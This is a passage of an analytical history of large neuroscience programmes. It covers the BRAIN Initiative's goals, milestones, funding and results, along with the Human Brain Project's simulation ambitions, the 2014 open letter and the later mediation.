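4. *Demonstrating causality:* develop tools that change a circuit's activity, so that researchers can see how behaviour changes with it.
5. *Identifying fundamental principles:* develop theories and methods of data analysis.
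6. *Advancing human neuroscience:* develop technology for studying the human brain and treating its disorders, partly with the help of patients whose treatment already involves brain monitoring or implants.
7. *From BRAIN Initiative to the brain:* combine all of this to discover how patterns of neural activity become thought, emotion, perception and action.

Goals 3 and 4 came more or less directly from the Brain Activity Map. Goals 1 and 2 added the cells and wiring that its critics had found missing. Goal 7 is the original mission, and the working group thought it expressed the initiative's vision better than any other goal. The group wrote twice that its focus was "not on technology per se" but on using tools to learn how the nervous system works. Yuste, whose proposal had centred on technology, noted that the planners added an aim devoted to applying the tools when they opened the initiative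 to the wider field. This aim gave neuroscientists who did not build instruments a reason to support the plan.

In a section headed "The Roads Not Taken", the group explained what it had left out. It preferred a concentrated effort on circuits to small advances in every area, and it wanted the initiative to supplement NIH's other neuroscience. It also decided against aiming the programme at particular diseases, and left clinical trials to the NIH institutes that already ran them. Kalil had asked about curing schizophrenia. The group expected better treatments in the longer term and planned some devices that might provide them, but the plan did not commit anyone to curing a disease.

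The group used the word "deliverables" loosely. Its section on them begins with tools and methods, then adds foundational knowledge of how the brain works, including the causes and effects of brain activity and the "computational logic" behind it. An outsider could check the tools, but nobody had stated what would count as knowing the computational logic.

The initiative would pursue all seven goals together, but its emphasis would change. In fiscal years 2016 to 2020 it would mainly develop and test technology, and from 2021 to 2025 it would mainly use that technology to answer fundamental questions. The group reasoned that the most serious scientific advances would come once the tools had been shown to work. It wanted the phases to overlap, because scientific questions help toolmakers decide what to build, and it expected some tool-building to continue to the end.

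The plan supported its case for a long first phase partly with the example of calcium indicators, proteins that change their fluorescence when a neuron is active. Researchers published the first genetically encoded indicator in 1997. The version that laboratories were using in 2014 dated from 2012 and had taken about five years of concentrated work and roughly $10 million. The principle had not changed, but the indicators had become useful for far more experiments. The money had gone into the step between delivering a tool and getting people to use it, which sponsors can easily overlook because the invention already exists. The example also shows a weakness in the timetable, because these indicators needed 15 years to mature, and a method invented in 2018 might well not be ready when the initiative turned to discovery in 2021.

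The working group set dates for the discovery phase and proposed more money for it than for the first phase. But Congress would still have to provide the money, and nobody yet knew which laboratories would do the work.

### How far anyone could check the milestones

The group proposed short-term milestones for the first five years and long-term ones for the next five. They include these:

| Area | Years 1 to 5 | Years 6 to 10 |
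|---|---|---|
| Census of mouse cell types | Complete two regions and make a preliminary census of at least four more | First draft for all major regions |
| Access to cell types in the mouse | More genetic tools for the first regions studied | Specific access to at least 200 types |
| Other species | Begin a census in other primates and humans | Census of selected regions in both |
| Recording combined with wiring | Record from as many neurons as possible in one zebrafish, then reconstruct its connections | Match connections to activity in the same brains |
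| Smallest volume that scans of the human brain can distinguish | 0.3 to 0.4 cubic millimetres, down from 2 to 8 | 0.1 cubic millimetres or better |

The census was the easiest of the large projects to define, and reviewers could check its progress by counting. The group recommended it partly because it "has an initial endpoint". The group suggested starting with regions such as the retina, where researchers had already made the most progress and might finish within three to five years. It also wanted laboratories to speed up the work tenfold in the first five years.

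In 2014 neuroscientists had not yet agreed on the criteria that define a cell type, and reaching agreement was the first short-term milestone. Neurons differ in shape, connections, electrical behaviour and the genes they use. Some of these properties change with experience, and some types may shade into one another. The group proposed to start from provisional types and refine them. It also suggested checking whether the types add up to 100 per cent of the cells, which would help reveal omissions. But a classification with a handful of very broad types would pass this check as easily as a fine one. A census can therefore be complete only at an agreed level of detail, and the group listed the right level among the questions that the research should answer.

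Comparing results between laboratories was another difficulty. The group considered the census much more complex than sequencing the genome, for which every laboratory had used the same standardised technology. The census would need several kinds of measurement, and laboratories had no common standard for some of them, especially electrical recordings.

Counting neurons is an easy but incomplete way to measure progress in large-scale recording. In 2014, according to the working group, laboratories could record from hundreds of neurons at once, and the group looked forward to recording from millions. But it also wanted recordings of complete networks, over long periods and in all areas of the brain, and a method could do well on one of these and badly on the others. The count itself could also be unreliable. One electrode often picks up several neurons, and researchers use software to work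 out which spikes came from which cell. Many laboratories had written their own programs for this, without any widely accepted standard, so two laboratories could presumably have counted different numbers of neurons in the same recording. The group warned that the lack of a standard made data from different laboratories hard to compare.

The zebrafish challenge avoids some of this by describing a particular experiment. Researchers would watch one fish for at least several hours while recording from as many of its neurons as possible. They would then preserve the same brain, image it at very high resolution and reconstruct many, perhaps all, of its connections. An outsider could tell whether somebody had done this, although "as many as possible" sets no minimum. The group had good reason to choose a small brain, since by one estimate it cited, reconstructing one cubic millimetre of cortex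 would take 10,000 person-years and cost more than $100 million. It therefore asked for methods 100 or 1,000 times faster, and wanted substantial progress on those methods before any large investment in such detailed maps.

Nobody could check Goal 7 in this way. The group hoped for a "comprehensive, mechanistic understanding of mental function", and it is hard to imagine reviewers voting on whether that had been achieved. The plan does contain some partial substitutes for such a check. In 2014, recording from neurons and also establishing their types and connections in the same study was an exceptional feat. The group thought new technology could make such experiments routine, and a reviewer could check the journals to see whether it had.

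The group also attached scientific questions to its goals, such as whether researchers can predict what a circuit does from its wiring diagram and whether some brain disorders result from characteristic faults in the wiring. Because the group wrote these questions in 2014, later reviewers could use them to judge progress on the mission without choosing questions to suit the results.

### The budget and the provision for revision

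The working group recommended that NIH's spending on the initiative rise to $400 million a year in fiscal years 2016 to 2020, then to $500 million a year until 2025. Ten years at those rates come to $4.5 billion, the total given in R&D World's *NIH Embraces Bold Vision for BRAIN Initiative* (2014), though a gradual climb to $400 million would cost somewhat less. By comparison, Live Science's *Ambitious Brain-Mapping Project's Science Goals Revealed* put the fiscal 2014 budget at $40 million. Bargmann said that the extra money should not be taken from existing NIH programmes, as the Brain Activity Map's proponents had also insisted.

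The group called its estimates provisional. It had considered the scope of the questions and the cost of related programmes, but acknowledged that it had not done a detailed cost analysis. The genome's planners could think in terms of a price per base and a known number of bases, whereas nobody knew how many tools an understanding of the brain would require. The $4.5 billion is therefore better read as the cost of a decade of vigorous work than as the price of reaching Goal 7.

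The group called its milestones very ambitious and did not expect researchers to meet all of them within the specified periods. "We won't reach all of these goals," Newsome said when the plan came out, adding that some would change and new ones would arise.

The group thought parts of its report would almost certainly be obsolete within several years. It recommended a scientific advisory board to help keep the goals up to date, with members from neuroscience, medicine, the physical sciences and ethics. Future leaders could decide that a milestone no longer mattered, and would judge each project by its "overall scientific momentum and achievement". The group also wanted scientists, patients and the public to ask regularly whether the plan was still the best use of NIH's money.

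Leaders needed some freedom to replace milestones, since a programme that had to build every tool on a 2014 list would have wasted money on outdated methods. But this freedom also made failure harder to detect, because leaders could replace a milestone they were going to miss. The genome plan had changed too, but reviewers could still measure progress against the finished sequence. The brain plan's equivalent was Goal 7, but reviewers could not use it to measure progress. A public list of dropped milestones, with the leaders' reasons, would have partly made up for this.

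Collins later convened a second working group to assess progress against the 2014 priorities and identify new opportunities, as NIH (2019) describes.

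## What the BRAIN Initiative built and what came of it

By 2025, the last year of the BRAIN Initiative's ten-year plan, neuroscientists had cell atlases of the whole mouse brain and the whole human brain, and a wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain. They also had a map of roughly a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that shows the cells' activity as well as their connections. NIH's BRAIN funding paid for much of this work, but the fly and cortex maps also depended on other funders.

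| Product | Published | Size | Main funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cell atlas | December 2023 | About 4 million sequenced cells, sorted into 5,322 clusters | NIH BRAIN Initiative |
| Human cell atlas | October 2023 | More than 3 million cell nuclei, sorted into 461 clusters | Mainly NIH BRAIN Initiative |
| Fly connectome (wiring diagram) | October 2024 | 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses | NIH BRAIN Initiative, Wellcome Trust and others; the Howard Hughes Medical Institute paid for the original images |
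| Map of mouse visual cortex | April 2025 | More than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses | IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, with support from the NIH BRAIN Initiative |

### Atlases, wiring diagrams and recordings

In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types in the whole mouse brain*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) describe how they made the mouse atlas. They separated brain tissue into single cells and sequenced the RNA in each, which shows the genes a cell is using. Software then grouped the cells that used similar genes. Because separating the cells loses their original locations, the team also cut thin slices of intact brain, tagged the RNA of several hundred genes with fluorescent labels, and matched about 4.3 million cells in the slices to the groups.

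The 2014 plan set a goal of producing a first draft covering all the major regions of the mouse brain by 2025, and the laboratories finished it almost two years early. The number of cell types they found depends on the level of detail. Yao and colleagues sorted the cells into 34 classes, then divided these into 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters. A separate team, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, reported nearly 5,000 clusters in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (2023). The similar totals are reassuring, although two teams can reach the same number while drawing different boundaries between types. Both teams defined types mainly by gene activity, whereas the planners had also wanted to consider a neuron's shape, connections and electrical behaviour.

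For the human atlas, Siletti, Hodge and colleagues sequenced RNA from cell nuclei taken from about 100 places in the brains of three dead donors (*Transcriptomic diversity of cell types across the adult human brain*, 2023). This coverage went beyond the plan, which had asked only for selected human regions, but three donors are too few to show how much brains differ from person to person.

The fly connectome began with images of one female fly's brain, which microscopists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia campus had cut into about 7,000 slices. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, used software to follow each neuron from slice to slice. Scientists and volunteers then corrected the software's mistakes on a shared website called FlyWire. The corrections took an estimated 33 person-years.

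The cortex map came from an IARPA programme called MICrONS, which aimed to improve machine learning by working out how the cortex computes. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) describes how researchers showed videos to a mouse while recording from about 75,000 of its neurons, then sliced up the same piece of brain and reconstructed its wiring. The original target was about 100,000 neurons, according to the second working group's mid-term review, *The Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies (BRAIN) Initiative 2.0* (NIH, 2019). People have corrected only a small part of the reconstruction by hand, and all of it comes from one animal.

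The MICrONS researchers recorded both what the mouse was shown and how its neurons were connected, which partly answered the critic who had called the Brain Activity Map incoherent.

Researchers took eight years to record from the million neurons that the Brain Activity Map proposal had projected for year 15. *High-speed, cortex-wide volumetric recording of neuroactivity at cellular resolution using light beads microscopy* (Demas, Manley and colleagues, 2021) reports recordings of up to about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex. At that scale, though, the microscope captured only about two images a second, which is too slow to record every spike because a neuron can fire many times between images.

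Electrodes can pick up individual spikes, but from far fewer cells. Neuropixels, the probe that did most to increase that number, records from hundreds of neurons at once. NIH acknowledged that the probe's development was funded outside the BRAIN Initiative. Four private organisations, including the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the Wellcome Trust, subsidised its distribution to other laboratories.

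### Who uses the products

Stanford researchers who had not built the human atlas have used it to study mental illness. *Mapping the cellular etiology of schizophrenia and complex brain phenotypes* (Duncan, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined the atlas with a large genetic study of schizophrenia and identified several cell types that make particular use of the genes linked to the disorder, including a class of inhibitory neurons and some cells in the amygdala. Researchers can now investigate these cells, but a genetic association does not prove that they cause the illness, and no treatment has yet come from the finding.

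The users and builders of the fly connectome are hard to separate. More than 100 laboratories belonged to the FlyWire consortium, and many of them corrected the reconstructions of the neurons they wanted to study. Proofreading is slow, and few people would do it for data they did not need.

Uptake of the initiative's new instruments and methods was less certain. In 2019 NIH's working group found that many of the most powerful techniques were too technically difficult for most neuroscience laboratories. Inventors had to give up their own time to train other people and repair their prototypes. The group pointed out that universities reward scientists much more for inventing things than for making them usable.

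Neuropixels was the group's example of how to do this well. Its backers had spent $10 million or more over at least five years, worked with an industrial manufacturer, and sold the probes for slightly more than they cost to make. They also ran training meetings twice a year and started with a few large laboratories before expanding. The initiative had begun to pay for similar work, including a 2018 scheme for spreading new technology, but only after concentrating on invention for several years.

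Few laboratories were sharing data effectively in 2019, and fewer still used a standard format. In January of that year, NIH announced that it would require researchers with BRAIN grants to deposit their data in public archives. By 2025 the archives held nearly 12 petabytes, and the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *NIH BRAIN Research Roadmap Innovation Domains* (2025) reported widespread adoption of two open data formats. The adoption of shared formats is a good sign, but the size of the archives is weaker evidence, because researchers had to deposit their data whether or not anyone wanted it. NIH's staff seem to have recognised this. They wrote that a planned data system would succeed only if people used and trusted it, and that they wanted use to go "beyond data sharing mandates".

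### Findings that needed the new maps

One question in the 2014 plan was whether researchers can predict what a circuit does from its wiring diagram. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) tried this in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, using the fly connectome to build a computer model of the whole fly brain. Every neuron in the model follows the same simple rule, adding up the signals it receives and firing when they pass a threshold. The wiring diagram determines which neurons signal to which, and each neuron's predicted chemical messenger determines whether its signals excite or inhibit the neurons that receive them.

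The team then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched the activity spread. The model correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which other neurons would trigger the feeding movements, and the researchers tested this by using light to activate those neurons in real flies. These predictions required a map of the whole brain, because the signals travel through cells that nobody would have known to include in a smaller model.

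It's an encouraging answer to the question, at least for a simple reflex in a small brain. The model leaves out a good deal, such as the hormones and other chemicals that change how a hungry fly behaves. Feeding and grooming are also relatively easy to model, since the path from sensation to movement is short. The result gives little reason to expect the same method to explain how a mouse makes a decision.

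The mouse cortex map has produced a more general finding. Experiments on small groups of cells had already suggested that neurons in the primary visual cortex tend to connect to others that respond to similar things. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, tested whether this holds more widely. They trained a neural network on the recordings until it could predict how each neuron would respond to new videos, then used it to estimate what each neuron responded to most strongly. They then compared pairs of connected neurons with pairs whose branches passed close together without connecting.

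Neurons with similar preferences were more likely to connect, both between layers of the cortex and between different visual areas. Once the researchers had allowed for how close the neurons' branches were, connections depended on the kind of feature each neuron responded to, not on its part of the visual field. The researchers needed data on the activity and wiring of the same cells, which nobody had on this scale before MICrONS. The result describes a regularity in how the cortex is built but doesn't yet explain how the mouse recognises what it sees. An artificial network that the team trained to classify images did develop similar wiring, though, and performed worse when they disrupted it.

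Some of the initiative's discovery money went to experiments that used other people's tools. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (International Brain Laboratory, 2025) describes one such experiment, by a group of laboratories funded by NIH, the Wellcome Trust and the Simons Foundation. Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice on the same task, in which a mouse turns a wheel to show where an image has appeared. They used Neuropixels probes to record from more than 600,000 neurons in 279 brain areas. Responses to the image were fairly limited, but activity related to the mouse's movements and rewards appeared almost everywhere, and signals related to its choice were also widespread. A laboratory that recorded from only one or two areas could easily have concluded that decisions are made there.

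### What became of Goal 7

The 2014 plan projected that work on Goal 7, explaining how brain activity becomes thought and action, would start slowly and grow once the tools were ready. At the halfway point, NIH's second working group found progress largely consistent with this. The initiative had given the goal "relatively modest funding" so far, and four grant schemes for studying circuits made 41 awards in 2018.

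The group did not list targets for Goal 7 because the goal concerns a broad approach that combines methods from the other six, and because the first group had not listed any either. Goal 7 was supposed to put the tools to use, but by 2019 it had become partly a plan for more tools. The group's summary of the goal consists mostly of things to build, such as tools for combining different measurements of a cell and maps that show both connections and cell types.

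The group's first major suggestion was to continue supporting technology development and the study of circuit components. It had reason to continue an approach that was working, and it described the census of cell types as ahead of schedule. It also acknowledged that the conceptual questions in the 2014 plan "still lack definitive answers" and that work on several of them was in its infancy. Support for theory had been piecemeal outside brain imaging. The 2014 group had proposed an inexpensive way to help, which was to have theorists spend three to six months with an experimental laboratory, but the initiative had not yet tried it.

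The second working group also suggested five examples of large projects for the years ahead:

- ways to reach and control medically important cell types in several species
- a comprehensive map of the mouse brain
- an atlas of human cell types
- an understanding of one circuit involved in a psychiatric symptom, good enough to protect or correct it
- an account of how the brain retrieves and uses memories.

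NIH later created large programmes for the first three, which all end in a product. The last two are closer to Goal 7, and NIH continued to fund work on questions like these mainly through the initiative's grants for research on particular circuits. Such questions were harder to organise into a single programme because nobody could say in advance what the finished work would consist of.

The planned shift to discovery therefore happened only in part. NIH did fund experiments that used the new tools, and many researchers valued the initiative for this. The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding* quotes Moriel Zelikowsky, a neurobiologist at the University of Utah, as saying that the initiative's point had been to apply cutting-edge tools and ask riskier questions that did not fit anywhere else at NIH. But discovery never clearly replaced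 building as the initiative's main work. A shortage of money does not explain this, at least at first, since the budget reached $680 million in 2023, well above the $500 million a year that the 2014 group had recommended for the discovery phase.

Patients have benefited from one part of the initiative, the work on implanted devices. Doctors have treated epilepsy and movement disorders with stimulators that measure a patient's brain signals and adjust in response. NIH's working group noted, however, that the technology was "already largely in place" before the initiative began, and that BRAIN funding had helped researchers make better use of it.

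### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

The initiative's planners assumed that researchers would understand circuits much better once they could measure them properly. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this assumption in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying neuroscience methods to something people already understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early home computers and the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and worked out all its connections, so anyone could simulate its 3,510 transistors.

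Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. They had access that neuroscientists lack: the complete wiring diagram, the state of every transistor at every moment, and the ability to disable any part and rerun the experiment.

They began with lesions, which in animal studies means damaging part of the brain and seeing what the animal can no longer do. When they removed the transistors one at a time, 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games from starting, and 385 stopped only one or two. The transistors that only *Donkey Kong* needed do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and that game happened to depend on them at that moment when the others did not. The usual logic of lesion studies would wrongly conclude that they were specialised for *Donkey Kong*.

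Other standard methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors switched on and off in step with the brightness of the last point drawn on the screen, which in neurons would suggest that they detect brightness. When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity across regions of the chip, they saw rhythms like those recorded from real brains, although the chip has no such rhythms in any useful sense. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into apparent types, yet the chip has only one physical type. A method that looks for patterns across all the transistors did better, picking out the chip's clock and the signal that controls memory reads and writes.

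Jonas and Kording did not recover from their data the explanation an engineer would give of how the chip works, which is that transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and registers (small stores for numbers), and these carry out a program by fetching one instruction at a time. They concluded that the same methods might fail to produce a meaningful understanding of the brain, "regardless of the amount of data".

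This is the most serious challenge to the BRAIN Initiative's approach, because it applies even if the initiative builds everything it set out to build. If perfect recordings, a complete connectome and precise control are not enough to understand a chip with 3,510 parts, a sponsor has little reason to expect them to be enough to understand a brain.

The comparison has weaknesses, several of which Jonas and Kording discussed. A chip is precise and has little redundancy, so one broken part can stop it from working, while a brain is noisy and can often work around the loss of a cell. Methods that average over many neurons may therefore suit brains better than they suit chips. In *Testing methods of neural systems understanding*, Lindsay and Bau (2023) proposed artificial neural networks as a better test because they learn from experience and spread their work across many similar units, as brains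 do. Researchers can also inspect every part of them.

Another reply is that Jonas and Kording deliberately experimented poorly. They recorded the chip while it ran complicated games and then searched the data for patterns. Someone who suspected that the chip could add would have given it two numbers and looked for the sum. Neuroscientists do design experiments of this kind, and the tools for controlling neurons make many more possible. The fly researchers succeeded partly because they started with a definite question about a particular behaviour. Jonas and Kording would probably have agreed, because they were criticising common methods, not claiming that brains are beyond understanding.

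The reply works as a defense of the tools, but it also means that experimenters need ideas about what a circuit might be doing before the data will help them. Brenner and Kuhn had both made a similar point about science in general. Work on the roundworm *C. elegans* suggests that the problem arises in biology too. White, Southgate and colleagues published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986, in *The structure of the nervous system of the nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. In 2019, NIH's working group still listed a complete computational theory of a simple animal, possibly the roundworm, as a long-term goal.

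The enthusiasts' simulated chip plays *Donkey Kong* perfectly, but a person could run it for years without learning what a register is. This raises a further difficulty for the fly model. A model that predicts behaviour correctly is useful, particularly to doctors who want to know what a treatment will do. But the planners never settled what the mission meant by "understand", so it is unclear whether such a model counts as understanding the brain.

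### The 2025 roadmap

In November 2025 the initiative published its plan for the following decade, NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Inventing the Future* (2025). It has four parts, which NIH calls innovation domains:

- *BRAIN Knowledgebase:* join the initiative's separate data archives into one system that researchers can search with the help of AI.
- *Precision Molecular Circuit Therapies:* develop treatments that use genes to reach and control particular cells in a faulty circuit.
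- *Accelerating Human Neuroscience:* carry knowledge and devices from animals to people, including first tests in patients.
- *BRAIN NeuroAI:* use findings about the brain to improve AI, and AI to study the brain.

The initiative's nearly 12 petabytes of data sit in nine separate repositories with different formats and access rules, so a researcher who wants to compare a cell's genes with its connections may have to work through several of them. The Knowledgebase is partly meant to fix this. NIH BRAIN Initiative proposed to spend the first two years on common standards and a shared search, and to add AI-powered searching between years six and ten. It also said that nobody could be sure who would maintain the archives in the long term, because they depended on grants that expire. EBRAINS, Europe's brain research platform, has faced the same question.

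The move towards therapies is a larger change. The 2014 group had decided against aiming the programme at particular diseases. In the detailed plans, the NIH BRAIN Initiative still described its approach as "disease-agnostic" and expected other parts of NIH and private companies to take treatments through their later stages. But in NINDS's *Inventing the Future of Neuroscience*, the directors of the initiative and of one of its parent institutes presented the roadmap as a call to people who share the goal of developing treatments for brain disorders. For a sponsor, this goal has an advantage over Goal 7, because a trial can show whether a treatment works. Understanding is still part of the plan. "Fundamental principles of brain function" is on the list of deliverables for the next ten years, along with a software system and health-monitoring devices. As in 2014, nobody specified how an outsider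 would check whether those principles had been found.

The initiative's staff wrote this plan, whereas outside scientists had chaired the working groups behind the two earlier ones. John Ngai, who directs the initiative's office, surveyed about 100 people who worked for it and then asked outside researchers to comment, according to The Transmitter. J. Anthony Movshon, a neuroscientist at New York University, called the result thoughtful but vague about how the initiative would reach its goals. "It doesn't give you something to argue with," he said. He also doubted how much the initiative could add in NeuroAI, where companies already spend heavily. Three outside experts found the plans for human neuroscience among the most convincing.

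The Transmitter reported that after the change in priorities, some proposals no longer had a suitable funder. It did not specify which ones. However, the remark followed Zelikowsky's description of the initiative as a place for cutting-edge tools and risky questions, so both toolmakers and people hoping to use the tools for basic discovery may have lost a source of funding. NINDS maintained that the roadmap would connect existing programmes rather than replace them. Both accounts could be true if the programmes survive but have less money for new applications.

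### Money after the peak

The initiative's budget fell from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in the 2025 financial year. Congress had scheduled much of this drop in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which promised the initiative $1.511 billion in uneven instalments ending in 2026. The instalment was $450 million in 2023, about two-thirds of that year's budget, and $91 million in 2025. Congress did not increase the initiative's regular funding to make up the difference, so laboratories lost money just as the discovery phase should have been finishing.

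The spending law that President Trump signed on 3 February 2026 gave the initiative $429 million for 2026, of which $195 million came from the Cures Act and $234 million from regular funding. That was a third more than in 2025 but still well below the peak. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in 'bad' NIH funding bill* (2026) warned that researchers might not notice much improvement. The law let NIH continue to pay for several years of a grant at once, which leaves less money for new grants in the same year. That practice helped cut the number of neuroscience grants by 37 per cent in 2025.

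The Cures Act money ends with 2026, and the House of Representatives' bill for 2027 contains none, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies*. If Congress keeps regular funding where it is and adds nothing, the initiative will have about $234 million, roughly a third of what it had in 2023. The House committee approved its bill in June 2026 by 34 votes to 28, according to Rock-Torcivia's *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research while cutting CDC* (2026). The Senate committee's version, released on 16 November, would give NIH as a whole $49 billion, slightly more than the House bill, according to WWNR Radio's *Capito Announces Proposed $110 Million for West Virginia Projects in Federal Spending*. Neither bill had become law by then, so the initiative was more than a month into the financial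 year without a final budget.

The initiative's leadership was also unsettled. Two NIH institute directors jointly lead it. An acting director had filled one post since June 2024, and the administration removed Walter Koroshetz from the other around the turn of 2026. Joshua Sanes, an emeritus professor at Harvard, told The Transmitter that if politics continued in the same direction, he did not expect the United States to achieve the roadmap's goals within ten years. Eve Marder of Brandeis University thought planning a decade ahead might be wasted effort when researchers did not know what would happen to their funding the next year. Many people she spoke to were struggling to keep their laboratories open.

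## The Human Brain Project: from a simulated brain to a research platform

The Human Brain Project was a European research programme that ran from October 2013 to September 2023. The European Commission chose it as one of its first two Flagships, long and expensive programmes meant to turn ambitious science into new industries. More than 500 researchers took part, from neuroscience, medicine, computing and robotics. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who founded the project, wanted to build a brain in a computer, whereas the planners of the US BRAIN Initiative had wanted better instruments for measuring brains. The project ended without a simulated brain, and its main legacy is EBRAINS, an online platform where researchers can find brain data, atlases and simulation software, and get access to supercomputers.

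### Two promises

Markram worked at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, where he had started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to reconstruct pieces of brain in a computer. Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* recounts that in a 2009 TED talk he called his mission a "detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain". NZ Herald quoted him as saying at the same conference that "we can do it in 10 years". His team could then model tens of thousands of neurons, roughly a millionth of the 86 billion or so in a human brain, a total given in National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?*.

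The case for simulation began with the fact that neuroscientists could never study every kind of brain at every age and in every disease. Human Brain Project (2013) therefore proposed to measure only what researchers had to and to predict the rest from existing knowledge. A critic of the Brain Activity Map had raised a similar difficulty, and Markram's answer was a model that researchers could run under any conditions.

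Markram promised to simulate the brain at the level of its cells, which specified how detailed the model would be but not how closely it had to behave like a real brain. Even if the simulation ran, reviewers would have needed an agreed measure of that similarity before they could call the work finished. A simulation that met the measure still would not by itself have explained how the brain works, as with the simulated microprocessor.

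The original funding proposal was more cautious. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation for the Commission, quotes its aim: "to build an integrated ICT infrastructure" (information and communication technology) for worldwide collaboration, and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". Emulating those capabilities is a looser goal than simulating every cell, because a chip that learned as efficiently as a brain might meet it.

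According to CORDIS, the EU's public record of the research it funds, the first grant was for deploying first versions of six computing platforms, creating a community of users inside and outside the project, and running pilot studies to demonstrate the platforms' scientific value. An outsider could check whether the platforms existed. The grant summary also includes the hope of emulating the brain, but with no date.

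The two promises were connected, because the platforms were also components of a system for simulating brains. *The Human Brain Project has begun*, from the Italian supercomputing centre Cineca, explains how they would work together. One platform would extract information from the thousands of scientific articles published every year and assemble it into a map of the brain, from single cells upwards. A second would use the map to build simulations, and a third would supply the computing power. *Introducing the Human Brain Project*, written while the project was still competing for the grant, likewise describes a research platform for combining all available data into models that researchers would test by simulation.

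Markram's version may have mattered more to the Commission than the wording of the grant. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not part of the project, doubted that it would have won the money without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal attached to it". Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a history of the project first published in *Nature* in 2023, quotes him. If he is right, the promise of a simulated brain helped secure the funding for a set of platforms.

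### The removal of cognitive neuroscience

Many neuroscientists objected to the idea of a simulated brain as soon as the Commission announced the award in January 2013. Open conflict began in 2014, when Markram and the two other members of the project's executive committee planned the second round of funding. They removed most of the work on cognitive neuroscience, which studies how the brain produces abilities such as memory and decision-making, and 18 laboratories left. Markram later said there had been a dispute over how to divide the money.

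The cut weakened the simulation as well as the neuroscience. A team that builds a model up from cells needs separate knowledge of what the whole brain does to tell whether the model is right, and the departing laboratories studied this. Mediators who later examined the dispute similarly said that leaving these scientists out "undercuts the ambitions of integrating and validating multiple approaches", according to Pesquisa FAPESP. The laboratories would also have been among the platforms' natural first users.

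In July 2014 neuroscientists published an open letter to the European Commission. They complained of an "overly narrow approach", according to GPS Daily, and asked for a review by independent scientists with a range of views. They also thought that the project's leaders had too much power and had oversold it to the public, and they threatened to boycott it. Many of the signatories believed that computer scientists had taken over a programme that was supposed to be about the brain.

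Published counts of the letter's signatures differ because people kept adding their names online. The letter began with more than 150 signatures. Grant gives more than 250 in *Human Brain Project Reviewed*, and Theil (2015) reports in *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong and How to Fix It* that the total quickly passed 800.

### The mediation

Two inquiries followed, and both reported in March 2015. The Commission's own reviewers called for "important corrective actions", according to Science|Business' *Europe’s €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says*. They found decent progress in some parts of the project but thought its leaders still had a great deal to do to unify it. They also told the leaders to avoid raising unrealistic expectations "at all costs". Six months later, in a presentation to its funders, Human Brain Project (2015) summarised the reviewers' report as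 a positive review of a good project that had met many of its goals.

The project's board of directors set up the other inquiry, a mediation chaired by Wolfgang Marquardt, who directed the Jülich Research Centre in Germany. His committee had 27 members from inside and outside the project. In a 53-page report, all but two of them agreed with the critics almost point by point.

Research Professional News gives 19 March 2015 as the publication date of this report. On 10 March, Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015) reported that the mediators had sent it to the board for approval. Pipa and colleagues date the report to 15 March 2014, which cannot be right because, by their own account, the open letter appeared in July 2014 and the mediation began that September. The project's presentation to its funders contains a similar error.

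The board had already acted on the main complaint about management. On 26 February 2015 it voted to disband the three-person executive committee, and the board's 22 members took over the decisions. The mediators found that Markram had belonged to all the bodies that decided, carried out or managed the project's work, and had also appointed members of the management team. A year later the project had a new structure, with separate boards for the member countries and for scientific leadership, and a directorate to manage the work.

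The mediators also made six recommendations about the science:

1. Define a single set of concrete long-term objectives that the project could achieve in the time available.
2. Concentrate on fewer activities.
3. Develop several models that complement one another and cover different scales, along with computing platforms that make use of them.
4. Bring cognitive and systems neuroscience back into the project.
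5. Spend part of the budget on open calls, so that outside researchers could join.
6. Describe the project's mission and objectives clearly and faithfully.

The first recommendation addressed the weakness in Markram's promise by asking for goals that people could achieve and recognise as achieved. According to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015), the mediators wanted the directors to divide the simulation work into smaller, better-defined parts, but did not ask them to give it up, and the third recommendation called for computing platforms to be developed alongside the models.

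The Commission and the project signed a new long-term agreement in October 2015. It restored cognitive neuroscience, with four new research projects receiving €8.9 million over two years, about a tenth of the next EU grant. Every group in the consortium would have to reapply for money every two years.

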